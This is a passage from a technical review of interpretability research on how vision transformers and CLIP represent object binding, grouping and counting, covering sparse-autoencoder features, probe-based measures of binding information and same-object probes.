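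To check the tracing, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and put patches back one by one. The feature's activation recovered faster when they began with the patches their method picked out than with the patches where the feature was most active. They then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before the ninth layer, they found few features that were active away from the patches that caused the activation, and those few were active only on the summary token. At layer 22, about 14% were active away from the cause. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, comes from one model, and depends on the inspectors' judgement. Even so, a heat map of activations from a late layer does not reliably show where things are.

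One of the layer 22 features was labelled "three", the closest any of these catalogues comes to a feature for how many objects there are. The label does not show whether the feature responds to three objects, to the digit 3, or to a typical arrangement of objects in threes. Even a feature that did respond to three objects would only record that there are three of something. In a picture of three dogs and two cats, the network would still have to attach "three" to the dogs.

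### Why cleaner neurons do not help

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that this problem is smaller than most people thought. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret after retraining.

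The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another language model have one dominant role, although some have several. When the comparison was random text, descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

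Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this simplifies the study of whole models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

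Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, the problem would remain. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to a token. If a dog neuron's vector is w and its activations on two patches are 0.9 and 0.7, it adds 0.9w to one token and 0.7w to the other, whether the patches lie on one dog or two. The difference in strength may come from lighting or from how typical the fur is. Since the direction is always w, the neuron cannot mark for later layers which dog is which.

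In an example from Shone and Dunlap's first post, one neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a clear, single function, but it does not distinguish the two Johns.

Finer detectors don't solve this either. Cammarata reports that a small network may have one car neuron for many kinds of car, and that in larger versions it splits into neurons for specific kinds. Two cars of the same kind still activate the same neuron. A neuron could in principle respond only to the edge between two dogs, which would help to separate them, but the evidence that neurons have one job each doesn't show that any of them does this.

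### Echo features

If a network does bind features, its method may distort the catalogue. Wattenberg and Viégas predict two such problems, and they call their own arguments conjectural. The first concerns networks that use a matrix to mark which item a feature belongs to, as in the scheme r = Ax + By. Take the simpler version

z = x + Ay,

where x = Σ_i a_i v_i holds the features of one item and y = Σ_i b_i v_i holds those of another. There are m possible features. Each a_i and b_i is 1 with probability 1/m and otherwise 0, independently of the rest, so each item has one feature on average. Substituting gives

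z = Σ_i a_i v_i + Σ_i b_i (A v_i).

If A is a random rotation and the space has 768 dimensions, the inner product of A v_i with any v_j is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04. So z is a sparse sum of 2m nearly perpendicular vectors that appear independently of each other. A sparse autoencoder has no information that A connects v_i to A v_i, and a good one will find all 2m of them:

{v_1, …, v_m, A v_1, …, A v_m}.

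The repeated vectors are the *echo features* mentioned earlier. An attention layer in a vision transformer could produce them if a patch token holds its own features directly and receives those of another patch through a matrix A. Then v_red means "red here" and A v_red means "red over there". Both have red things in their top-activating images, so the catalogue lists "red" twice. A researcher who merges such pairs as duplicates loses the binding, because v_red + A v_blue and v_blue + A v_red are different vectors but both become "red, blue".

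Echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a network's behaviour is sometimes not the best for changing it. A probe may do well by reading A v_i alone, while the network's output depends mostly on v_i. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction would then have little effect on the output.

Wattenberg and Viégas point to a few signs of such duplication in language models, including an autoencoder with separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and prepositions in writing about poetry. As a stronger test, they suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates. Later evidence on the prediction is less direct. Han and colleagues found non-local features, which show that patch tokens take on information about distant patches, as echoes require, but a feature such as "Despair" is not one half of a matched pair. Shone and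 Dunlap report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a language model, so a network probably doesn't rotate its whole feature set from layer to layer. It could still apply a matrix only to what attention moves between tokens.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two large language embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Many features in the small dictionaries reappear in all the larger ones, contrary to the common view that features are unstable and split as a dictionary grows. This makes it less likely that large catalogues are full of arbitrary fragments. But it isn't evidence against echoes, because in the derivation both v_i and A v_i are real, stable directions that a large enough dictionary should find every time.

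### Dark matter

A catalogue may also miss some information altogether, and Wattenberg and Viégas call this missing information *dark matter*. This could happen if a network binds two items by multiplying their feature codes. With m features, there are up to m² directions for pairs, so 1,000 features give up to a million. Each pair is much rarer than its parts, and an autoencoder may see too few examples to learn it. Uselis and colleagues found that transformers trained on synthetic scenes multiply feature codes, so the concern is not only theoretical.

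The more serious case is information that a network holds as a reference between tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas take the idea from work on language models by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in which two tokens belong together if a certain part of each, its ID vector, is nearly the same:

A_id t_i ≈ A_id t_j.

The ID has to match within one input and differ from the other IDs there, but it doesn't have to be the same from one input to the next.

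An object ID of this kind would not show up as a feature. Suppose the ID part has two dimensions, so that each ID is an angle. In one photograph of two dogs, the left dog's patches have the angle 20° and the right dog's 200°. In the next photograph the angles are 130° and 310°. Over thousands of photographs, the angles spread evenly around the circle. No direction is tied to any particular content, so the patches that most activate a given direction would be a random mixture of fur, sky and furniture. A researcher would probably discard it as noise, and a probe trained on single patches to recognise "the left dog" from these two dimensions would do no better than chance. Yet the researcher could tell whether two patches in the same photograph belong to the same dog by comparing their angles.

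Later evidence for this kind of information is stronger than the evidence for echoes. In pretrained vision transformers, probes on pairs of patch tokens can often predict whether two patches belong to the same object. Results on neurons limit the room for other kinds of dark matter. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations of one model's specialised neurons, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute lies in their strong, describable activations. But a network can also pass references between tokens through attention, which that experiment left in place.

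Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training autoencoders on the differences between tokens instead of on the tokens themselves. In the example with angles, the ID parts of two patches on the same dog have a difference of zero, whatever the angle, so the same-dog relation takes the same form in every photograph.

### Checks before calling a feature an object

Interpreters can test whether a feature stands for an object, and not only for a property, by making a few controlled changes to the image and the network. The table gives the expected results for a feature that marks dogs.

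| Change | If the feature codes presence | If the network represents separate dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Add an identical second dog | The maximum stays about the same; the sum rises with the added dog patches | A count read from the activations goes from one to two |
| Swap colours between two dogs | Pooled activations stay the same | Some activation follows the pairing |
| Enlarge the only dog | The sum rises | The count stays at one |
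| Erase the feature on one dog's patches | The network still reports a dog | The network reports one dog fewer, and the other keeps its attributes |

A test of whether a network distinguishes two dogs should use identical copies of one dog, because two different dogs could be told apart by their features alone. If the activation map shows two separate regions, the tester can move the dogs together until they touch. If the count then drops to one, it depended on the gap between them.

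The swap also needs to vary the objects' positions, because otherwise a feature that responds to "red on the left" could be mistaken for one that responds to "red square". Two pairings and two arrangements give four pictures. A "red square" feature is active in the two that contain a red square, while a "red on the left" feature is active in one of these and in one that contains a red circle. Both pairings should also be equally familiar, as with the white cup and blue bowl earlier.

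In most photographs, the total area that objects cover rises with their number, so it is best to vary the two independently, for example by showing one to four dogs at several total areas. A feature that tracks number should change with the number of dogs when the total area is fixed, and stay the same when only the area changes. Contrast and overlap should also be varied independently of number.

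Activation patching needs a control in which the researcher makes an equally large change to patches that contain no dog. Han and colleagues' results support choosing the patches by tracing what causes the activation, since information about a dog may sit in tokens far from it. The procedure that Stevens and colleagues use adds the reconstruction error e back unchanged. If the autoencoder has missed the ID vectors, they remain in e, so the edit doesn't change them. A null result then shows only that the edited feature does not carry the object's identity. To find out whether the tokens carry it at all, the researcher has to exchange the complete tokens of the two dogs, including e.

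## How much one vector for a whole image keeps

Patch tokens preserve the locations of features, but many systems discard them and keep a single vector for the whole image, which is easy to store, search and compare with a caption. A vector of several hundred numbers can encode far more than which features are present. Huang and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of that capacity a trained network uses for binding.

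### Binding information in bits

They describe each scene by two lists of zeros and ones. The *feature code* F has one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene. The *object code* O has one entry per possible combination of features, such as "red square", which is 1 if the scene contains an object with that combination. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same F as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, but a different O. O determines F, because a scene with a red square must contain red and a square, but F usually does not determine O.

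The uncertainty, or entropy, H(O) is the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) it takes to specify O for a scene from a given collection. H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who can read the representation Z, for example the summary token. *Binding information* is the difference,

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

Some of this is only information about which features are present, which Huang and colleagues write as I(F; Z). Because O determines F, subtracting it leaves the information about pairing:

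I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

Suppose a collection contains only the two swapped pictures, equally often. F is the same for both, so H(F) = 0, while H(O) = 1 bit. A plain sum of feature vectors is also the same for both, so it provides 0 bits of binding information, whereas a representation that separates them provides 1 bit.

Nobody can compute H(O | Z) exactly for a trained network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with probes. A probe's average loss equals H(O | Z) plus a nonnegative error due to the probe's imperfections. The estimate of binding information is therefore a lower bound, which a better probe can raise. By this definition, no layer can contain more binding information than the pixels do. A network can only lose the information or make it easier for a probe to extract, so the results depend on the probe.

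### Eighteen objects in one picture

The main test used 8 colours and 8 shapes, which gives 64 possible objects. For each image, Huang and colleagues picked 6 colours and 6 shapes, then 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared, and placed the objects without overlap. Each choice of colours and shapes allows 8,058,525,440 sets of 18 objects, or 32.9 bits. The test images covered 131 choices that did not occur in training, or 7.0 bits. So H(F) was 7.0 bits and H(O) was 39.9 bits, and most of the uncertainty was about which colours went with which shapes.

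They then trained probes on the frozen activations of DINOv2-Large, a large version of the caption-free model described earlier.

| Input | Probe | Binding information, I(O; Z) | Share of H(O) | Share of the pairing information beyond F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
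| All patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Accuracy would have overstated how much information the summary token keeps. The deep probe was right about 90% of the time on whether a given combination was present, but always answering "absent" would be right 71.9% of the time. The token is large enough to hold 39.9 bits, since it has many more numbers than that, but training may not have rewarded storing them.

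The attention probe learns a query for each combination, uses it to compute a weighted average of the patch tokens, and applies a quadratic function to the result. When the target object was in the image, the highest weight almost always fell on a patch of that object. The objects did not overlap, so a token on the red square would mostly contain that square's features, and the probe could rely on location. The 92.2% shows that colour and shape can be read together at the right place, but finding out whether the network groups the patches of one object takes a separate test.

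### Why the quadratic probe does so much better

A linear probe computes w · z + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector z plus a constant. A quadratic probe computes zᵀWz + b, which can multiply one weighted sum of those numbers by another. To see why this matters for binding, suppose the vector stores a tag of +1 or −1 for each feature, and features of the same object share a tag. Which object gets which tag varies from image to image. In a scene with one red thing and one square thing, let r be the tag of "red" and s the tag of "square". If the red thing is the square, (r, s) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Otherwise, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

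A linear probe computes w₁r + w₂s + b. Its output averages b over the first two cases and over the last two, so no weights can separate the two pairs. The product rs is 1 in the first two cases and −1 in the others. This product is the simplest form of the object ID described in the last section, and reading it requires comparing two parts of the vector.

Huang and colleagues found signs that the summary token has a structure of this general type. They built a quadratic probe in which all red objects share one matrix for red, and all squares share one matrix for square:

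score(red square) = (U_red z) · (V_square z) + b.

This probe has a sixth of the parameters of the full quadratic probe, and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. The deep probe recovered only 1.5 bits more than the full quadratic probe, with about 46 times as many parameters. So most of the decodable binding information seems to lie in products of a colour reading and a shape reading. The tags are one scheme that would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not show which scheme produced it.

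The choice of probe can therefore reverse a conclusion. A researcher who used only linear probes on this token would have found 0.8% of the pairing information and might have concluded that the token encodes only which features are present.

### Occlusion, photographs and copies

For other kinds of image, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the patch tokens, so these results come from two vectors rather than one. They rendered scenes of solid objects from different camera heights, and objects hide one another more when the camera is lower. For DINOv2-Large, the share of pairing information recovered fell from 58.7% at the highest camera height to 45.0% at the lowest.

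They also used photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. When 20 common kinds of object were paired with 20 colours, the probes recovered 41.8% for DINOv2-Large and 45.8% for CLIP. With 20 common attributes of any kind, they recovered 47.0% for DINOv2-Large and 39.9% for CLIP. Giving CLIP larger input images, 336 pixels on a side instead of 224, improved every result, and the figure for coloured shapes rose from 47.7% to 56.4%. The percentages for photographs are less reliable than the others, because the researchers could not control which objects occurred together and estimated H(O | F) by assuming that objects occur independently.

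Huang and colleagues note that a model might not use the information their probes decode. The method also needs a fixed list of discrete features.

A more important limit for counting is that an entry of O, like a tick in the grids of colours and shapes, does not record the number of copies, so a representation could score 100% without containing a count. Huang and colleagues assume that no two objects have exactly the same features and suggest using location to distinguish apparent duplicates. If the features included positions such as "top left", two red squares in different corners would have separate entries, but O would be much longer. The main test did not include location. Its images never repeated a combination and always held 18 objects, so it did not test counting.

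### CLIP: binding lost in the matching

CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. In 2022 Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground, a benchmark that tests whether such models capture how the parts of a scene relate. In 2023 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP often behaves like a *bag of words*, treating a picture or caption as an unordered set of concepts. Koishigarina and colleagues used the same kind of test, in which the model chooses between a correct caption, such as "orange square and blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and CLIP was right 56% of the time on rendered solid shapes and 50% to 51% on two sets of coloured animals.

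Some earlier tests of CLIP used captions that named only one object. Koishigarina and colleagues consider these tests unfair because CLIP learned to match captions to whole images. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the caption "yellow cube" describes neither object, but it names the color of one and the shape of the other.

A failure to match could mean that the image vector lacks the pairing, or that it contains the pairing in a form the caption vector does not share. To tell these apart, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on each kind of vector separately. Probes for the colour of a given object were right 96% of the time on image vectors and 100% of the time on caption vectors.

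The accuracy of probes on image vectors fell from about 0.9 in scenes with two objects to around 0.6 in scenes with up to ten, while caption probes stayed above 0.8. The scoring explains some of the drop, because a prediction for a scene with several cubes counted as correct only if it listed the colours of all of them. That gets harder as cubes are added, even if the vector is equally informative about each.

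A search task avoids this problem. Koishigarina and colleagues filled images with green spheres and red cubes, and added one red sphere to half of them. Every image contains red objects and spheres, so a code that records only which features are present cannot tell the two halves apart. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vector could tell them apart with more than 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects, while accuracy at matching the same images to captions stayed at chance.

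Differences in task and model may explain why these linear probes succeeded while Huang and colleagues found 0.8%. The search task concerns one known combination, and the colour probes start from a known shape in a scene with few objects. Huang and colleagues required all 64 combinations at once in scenes with 18 objects, and used a different model.

If the pairing is in both vectors but in different forms, a suitable translation should restore the match. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders frozen and trained a single matrix A to apply to the caption vector, so that the score became

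image vector · (A × caption vector).

The training included captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on test images of the shapes, and from 50% to 94% on the harder set of animals. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%, close to the 75% reached by retraining all of CLIP. The matrix made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

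CLIP's training only weakly rewards aligning the pairings of colour and object between images and text. The model learns to pick the right caption for an image from a batch, and the names of the objects are usually enough for this because a batch seldom contains the same caption with its colours swapped.

Uselis and colleagues found more evidence that CLIP's image vector contains usable parts for whole objects. They subtracted the estimated vector for one object from a scene's vector and added that of another. For rendered shapes, probes then classified the edited vector as the new scene 98% of the time. They also trained networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of objects. On objects absent from training, however, the predictions identified the features more than 80% of the time in most conditions but the objects at most 20% of the time. A matrix like A may therefore work less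 well for objects whose combination of features is new. Koishigarina and colleagues tested theirs on new pairs of objects, but a red cube in a test scene would almost certainly have appeared in training beside something else, so their results don't show how well the matrix handles entirely new combinations.

### Does the vector record how many?

The early evidence on number also came from matching images to captions. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, a set of 540 web images that each show two to ten objects of one kind. For each image, the model chose among nine captions that differed only in the number. A standard CLIP model was right 31.67% of the time, against 11% for guessing, and was off by 1.53 on average. The model was then trained further with an added objective, which rewarded it for scoring a correct caption such as "five dogs" above the same caption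 with another number. Accuracy rose to 75.93% and the average error fell to 0.49.

The gain shows that one vector can encode counts up to ten well enough to match captions, at least for images like these. Many of the images with higher counts were simple flat arrangements of objects, and the evaluation stopped at ten. Training changed both the image and text encoders, so the gain doesn't show whether the image vector already held the count before training.

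Captions give a model few chances to learn to count. After filtering 400 million web images for captions whose number matched the visible objects, the same researchers had about 158,000 images for "two" and around 100 for "ten". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 1.7% of captions in a larger web collection state a count of things visible in the image. People write "a group of cats" because the exact number rarely matters to the reader. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP-type models did not learn to count when they were made larger or trained on more data, though adding captions written to include such details helped.

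Probing the image vector directly gives a better result for rough quantity. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) looked for a single direction in the space of image vectors that orders photographs of crowds by number of people. Averaged over seven encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, the correlation between the predicted and the true order was 0.73 to 0.87 on three collections, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For untrained networks it was 0.12 to 0.22. A nonlinear probe improved the result by less than 0.02, so the information about order is almost entirely linear, unlike the pairing information in DINOv2's summary token.

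Ranking crowds by size doesn't require separating people, however, because a dense crowd has a different texture from a sparse one. The pictures in one collection show from 49 to 12,865 people. A vector that recorded only the amount and fineness of crowd texture could rank them well and still be far off on the exact numbers.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied the step from two to three in 46 encoders and four kinds of image: dots, rendered spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. Within each kind, they matched every image of "two" with a similar image of "three" and subtracted their vectors. They measured the cosine between each difference and the average of the others to test whether the differences pointed the same way. The differences were more aligned than expected by chance in every encoder and every kind of image.

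The direction found in one kind of image carried over to another more than chance in only 46.9% of the tests, compared with 99.3% for the step from dog to horse. Some failures are expected, since a handwritten 3 is a symbol and doesn't contain three objects. Dots and spheres make a fairer comparison, because both involve a number of separate items. The cosine between their directions was 0.05 or indistinguishable from chance in a transformer trained on category labels, 0.21 to 0.29 in CLIP, and 0.49 to 0.54 in SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but has a different training objective. Models trained with captions seem to represent this step more generally, although even the highest cosine is well below 1.

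A direction that is consistent within one kind of image may reflect something that grows with the count, such as the area the dots cover, rather than the count itself. The study also did not test whether the exact number can be read out. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) controls for such factors in 10,800 synthetic images and finds information about number early in the vision encoders of vision-language models. But those models usually pass all the patch tokens to their language part, so the number may be readable from those tokens without being readable from one vector for the whole image.

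## Which patches belong to the same object: the grouping signal in pretrained vision transformers

Huang and colleagues recovered nearly all the pairings of colour and shape from patch tokens, but they did not test whether the network groups the patches of one object. If one dog covers forty patches and another covers the ten next to them, the tokens would need to encode which patches belong to the same dog. Some networks have a built-in component for this, such as slots that compete for patches. An ordinary vision transformer has none, and Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether it learns to group patches during pretraining anyway.

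### The same-object question and its probes

Li and colleagues call the relation *IsSameObject*. For two patch tokens from the same layer of a frozen network, it is 1 if the patches lie on the same object and 0 otherwise. They trained probes to predict it on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. Each photograph gives 1,369 patches, and training used the pairs among 64 of them drawn at random. Most of these pairs lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

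Each probe combines x and y in its own way and so tests a different guess about how the network stores the relation. The *linear probe* gives each patch a score and adds the two scores:

φ(x, y) = Wx + Wy,

where W is a single row of weights. As in the earlier example with tags of +1 and −1, a sum of two readings cannot show whether they match, whereas a product can.

The *diagonal quadratic probe* multiplies matching entries of the two vectors, with a weight for each entry:

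φ(x, y) = Σ_k w_k x_k y_k.

It can detect matching tags only if individual entries of the tokens carry them. The *full quadratic probe* can also use information spread over many entries:

φ(x, y) = xᵀWᵀWy = (Wx) · (Wy).

Here W is a matrix that turns each token into a much shorter vector, and the probe compares the two short vectors.

The *pointwise class probe* works without comparing the tokens at all. It learns to name the category of each patch and then computes the probability that the two names agree:

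p = softmax(W_c x), q = softmax(W_c y), φ(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) q(c),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and c runs over the categories. For patches on two different dogs, both p and q favour "dog", and the probe wrongly joins them. Li and colleagues also trained the same formula directly on same-or-different answers, which lets it keep distinctions that the category names would discard.

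In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe beat all the others from the middle layers onward. Its lead over the diagonal version suggests that the network spreads the information over many entries, and its lead over the class probes suggests that the tokens hold more than category. The class formula did better when trained on pairs than on category names, but still did worse than the quadratic probe. So did plain comparisons of the two tokens, such as cosine similarity. A single threshold on the distance between the two vectors reached 77.16%.

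Attention compares tokens in the same mathematical form as the quadratic probe. The score q_i · k_j equals x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_j, where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. An attention head could therefore, in principle, use the same information as the probe. In two middle layers, Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 between the probe's scores and the next layer's attention weights. These correlations are small, though attention serves many other purposes.

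The probe's accuracy peaked at 90.2% in DINOv2-Large, about three quarters of the way through the network, and at 86.7% to 88.8% in the other sizes of DINOv2. It reached 84.2% in CLIP and 82.9% in MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. In a transformer trained on ImageNet's category labels it reached only 76.3%, less than the distance threshold had achieved on DINOv2. Since all these networks share one basic architecture, Li and colleagues conclude that grouping comes from the training objective. They reason that MAE, for example, has to determine which object a hidden patch between two objects belongs to, while an ImageNet label names only the main object and so does not train the network to group patches. They did not test these explanations, and they say the role of the objective needs more analysis. The paper is also inconsistent about MAE, which the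 caption of an appendix plot describes as close to the baseline.

### Identical cars, and where position goes

Most random pairs of patches from a photograph do not test whether a probe can tell two instances of the same category apart. Li and colleagues therefore made a harder image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red of a car and the boat's hull. In middle layers, it grouped the patches of each object separately. In later layers, it grouped patches by category and increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

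A simpler picture, with two identical cars and a boat, shows that the change involves a trade-off. Before layer 12, the probe correctly scored pairs of patches that spanned the two cars near 0, but it scored pairs within one car around 0.5, so it did not yet identify them as belonging together. In deeper layers, the scores within a car moved toward 1, but so did many of the scores between the cars. By the last layer, the scores for pairs that spanned the two cars had a strong peak at 1.

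Position codes explain how the middle layers can separate identical objects. Li and colleagues prove that two patches with the same pixels and position code have the same query, so they give the same attention weights to every other token and receive the same update. Any difference between matching patches of two identical cars must therefore start from their position codes. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to read each patch's coordinates from its token, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and later drops it to make room for meaning. The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence comes from a few test pictures and does not show that losing position causes the merging.

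### A feature part and a binding part

Li and colleagues assume that each token is a sum of two parts,

h(x) = f(x) + b(x),

where f holds the patch's own features, such as texture and shape, and b holds the information that determines which other patches it belongs with. If A and B are identical cars and x_A and x_B are matching patches on them, the feature parts should nearly cancel:

h(x_A) − h(x_B) ≈ b(x_A) − b(x_B).

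Li and colleagues put four identical cars in a picture and computed these differences, patch by patch, between car A and each of the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, in the three directions along which they varied most. Li and colleagues conclude that the binding part occupies a *low-dimensional subspace*, meaning that a few of the token's hundreds of directions are enough to describe it.

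The clusters don't show whether those directions encode an object or a place. Each of the other three cars has all its patches displaced by the same amount from the matching patches of car A, so the differences would form three clusters even if the tokens carried only coordinates. The derivation can't rule this out, because Li and colleagues assign any difference in position to b.

Photographs rarely contain identical patches, so there they use the trained quadratic probe to pick out the binding part. They take b to be the token's projection by the matrix W onto the directions that matter for deciding whether two patches belong to the same object.

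### Changing the binding part

To test whether the binding part matters, Li and colleagues changed it at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large and retrained simple linear classifiers to segment the images. They scored the results by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap measure described earlier, given here in percent. Randomly shuffling the binding parts among the patches of an image cut instance segmentation from 35.14 to 28.19, and shuffling half of them cut it to 31.39. Segmentation by category fell less under the full shuffle, from 44.14 to 39.20. DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, which suggests that the information helps with the task DINOv2 was trained on.

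They also moved the binding parts toward the true grouping. Using the outlines that people had drawn, they replaced each patch's binding part b_i by

(1 − α) × (average b over the patch's object) + α × b_i.

With α = 0, every patch of an object has the same binding part, and the instance segmentation score rose from 35.14 to 37.02. The category segmentation score rose slightly at α = 0.5 and fell slightly at α = 0.

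These results show that the classifiers can use the information in these directions. But shuffling any substantial part of a token may harm segmentation, so we would need to compare the damage with that from an equally large change along other directions to know how much is specific to binding. The gain from injection is also small, given that the injection supplies the correct answer. Li and colleagues write that they "do not establish a causal relationship between object binding and downstream task performance". They also call the clean split into f and b a simplification, and they test usefulness on segmentation but not on tasks such as visual reasoning.

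### The signal weakens with distance

Patches of one object can lie side by side or at opposite ends of it, and this makes a large difference. Measurements from October 2026, made with the same kind of probe, show that the probability of joining two patches of one object falls as the distance d between them grows. The curve is roughly

P(joined) ≈ c + a · exp(−d/λ),

where c is a floor that remains at long distances, a sets the size of the drop and λ is a length scale. On COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.44 with a λ of about 5.5 patches. At that rate, the part above the floor shrinks to 37% of its starting value after 5.5 patches and to 14% after 11. The exact λ depends on how one groups the distances and on the probe, but the decline appeared with three families of probe, on ADE20K as well as COCO, and in both DINO models and CLIP.

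The probe was least accurate on large objects because they contain more pairs of distant patches. It was right on 97.5% of pairs from small objects and 61.6% of pairs from large ones. The decline in accuracy with distance did not depend on the object's size.

The floor seems to reflect category. The probe joined patches from two objects of the same category more often than patches from two objects of different categories, even after matching for size. The gap peaked at 13.5 percentage points in the middle of DINOv2 and at 12.5 points early in its successor, DINOv3, then shrank to about 4 to 6 points in the last layer of each. Across the four layers measured in each model, the floor tended to be higher where the gap was larger. Four layers are too few to establish the link, but it would make sense, since a probe that joins distant patches of one train because both look like train will also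 join patches from two different trains.

None of this contradicts the probe's 90.2% accuracy. In Li and colleagues' data, 27.4% of pairs lie on one object, and the probe is wrong on 9.8% of all pairs. If all the errors fell on same-object pairs, the probe would miss 36% of them (9.8/27.4). Pairs that span two instances of one category may be rare. If they made up 2% of all pairs, a probe that got every one wrong would lose only two percentage points. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how well the probe separates different kinds of things, such as a dog and the lawn.

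Two ways of measuring binding give different results for occlusion. In the October measurements, partly hidden objects at first seemed harder to group, but such objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. After matching for size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2, with uncertainties of 0.7 and 0.5. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found less binding information in scenes with more occlusion. The pair test uses only visible patches, and a post in front of a dog does not change how the dog's visible patches look. Huang and colleagues' measure depends on recovering each object's colour and shape. Hiding half of a cylinder removes evidence about its shape, which correctly grouping the remaining patches does not restore. The scenes also differed, since the pair test used photographs and Huang and colleagues used rendered solids.

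### People slow down with distance too

Grouping that depends on distance is not necessarily defective, because human grouping depends on it too. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether the dots lay on the same object. The students were right on 90% of trials. They answered more slowly when dots on the same object were farther apart, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects.

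Adeli and colleagues then trained a small network to answer the same question from the two patch tokens under the dots. They matched distances between the same-object and different-object trials so that distance alone could not give the answer, and chance accuracy was 50%. The network's accuracy was 91.9% for DINOv3, 89.0% for DINOv2, 80.7% for MAE and 70.6% to 72.2% for transformers trained on category labels. When they trained a similar readout to predict reaction times, the DINOv3 version reproduced the slowing with distance.

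The similarity is limited, because people can take longer over a hard pair and usually get it right, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its probe makes more errors on hard pairs.

Adeli and colleagues also provide better evidence than Li and colleagues that grouping depends on how a network relates patches to one another. They took four networks trained on category labels, two of them convolutional, and retrained them to match the similarities between patches in DINOv3 while still classifying ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points.

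### Contours

Neighbouring patches can also be linked by an edge that continues from one to the next. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) tested this with pictures of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, so that neither colour nor shape could distinguish them. Quadratic probes classified pairs of patches as belonging to the same blob or different blobs with 90% to 99% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers broke the outlines by rotating the patches or swapping them within an object, accuracy fell to between 81% and 87%. The same changes to open curves reduced accuracy from 87–97% to 75–81%.

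Continuous contours help, but the probes remain well above chance without them, presumably because nearby patches still tend to belong together. Part of the drop in performance may also arise because the probes were trained on intact shapes and tested on scrambled ones.

Tartaglini and Lepori found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more to a neighbouring patch when the contour continues into it. Replacing the output of five such heads with its average usually reduced the probes' accuracy more on intact shapes than on scrambled ones. This suggests that the heads contribute to grouping, although some other sets of heads may too. The researchers call the result somewhat preliminary.

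### Same category, same distance

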